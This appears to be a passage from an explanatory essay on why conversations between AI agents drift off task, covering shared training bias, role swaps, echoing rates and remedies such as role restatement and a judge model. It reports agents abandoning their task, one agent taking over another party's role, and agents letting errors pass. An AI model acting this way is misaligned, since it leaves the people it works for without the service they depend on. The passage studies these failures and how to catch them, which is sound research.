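Some evidence also counts against the prediction. The employee caught the onion contract after both agents had accepted it. In one case that early testers of Claude Mythos Preview reported to Anthropic, a subagent doing part of the model's job returned wrong information. The model noticed the error, then found and fixed its cause. These are isolated cases, but they suggest that a reader with different information or the job of checking can catch an error late. None of these studies varied when a checker first saw an error, so the prediction remains plausible but untested.

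### Habit or missing repair?

A shared bias may explain drift more simply than a failure of repair does. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* argues that training gave Claude a slight bias towards talking about consciousness and spirituality, and that the bias accumulates when two copies respond to each other. This is the same process as in the 10 per cent example. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, someone who read the transcripts recalls that they consistently moved from consciousness to gratitude to bliss, as one would expect if a shared bias caused the drift.

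Several other results support this explanation. Newer models ended up in different states in nearly the same experiment, and models given the same instructions echoed at very different rates. Echoing also became more likely as conversations went on. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that models may pay less attention to their original instructions as the context grows, but they did not test this by examining the models' internal activity.

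Habits and long contexts explain the direction of a conversation better than a theory of repair can, but repair might still stop the drift. An agent with a strong tendency to drift could still respond when a partner asks, "How does this help the shop?" An experimenter could insert that question into some drifting conversations and a neutral message of the same length into others. If the question brought agents back to their task more often, that would suggest that the lack of objections helps drift continue. If both messages worked equally well, any interruption might be enough.

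### What could replace the missing objection?

Making agents restate their role can prevent some drift. Shekkizhar and colleagues required each reply to include a short description of the agent's own role, which the software removed before passing the message on. With this requirement, the rate of echoing was 9 per cent for the GPT and Claude Sonnet models they tested. The earlier averages of about a third aren't directly comparable because they included Gemini models, which had some of the highest rates and were not tested here.

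Later reminders did not work. In another version, the software added the agent's role to one of its earlier messages every few turns, but a customer's agent that had already begun to speak for the hotel copied the reminder into its own message and stayed in the wrong role. Stronger instructions at the start were not enough either. Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in roughly two thirds of conversations even when it was told it was not responsible for the hotel's success.

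A fresh reader can find problems that the participants have let pass, at least if it knows what to look for. The GPT-4o judge had a description of each role and examples of phrases that would be out of place. It found 95 per cent of the role swaps human reviewers identified, and 87 per cent of the conversations it flagged contained one. Half of the sample came from conversations the judge had already flagged, so it would probably miss somewhat more in ordinary use. The models in Bensen's test had no such description and found nothing, although a reversed plan is also much harder to spot than a customer welcoming guests to a hotel. Both tests used finished conversations, so they do not show whether a reader could correct agents while they were still talking.

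Outside records let agents check a message against something other than the previous message. In Project Vend, Anthropic told Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering a request. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic. Anthropic counts this among its most effective changes, though it introduced new models and tools during the same period and did not measure the effect separately. Anthropic eventually dealt with Cash's all-night rambling by giving the agent firmer instructions.
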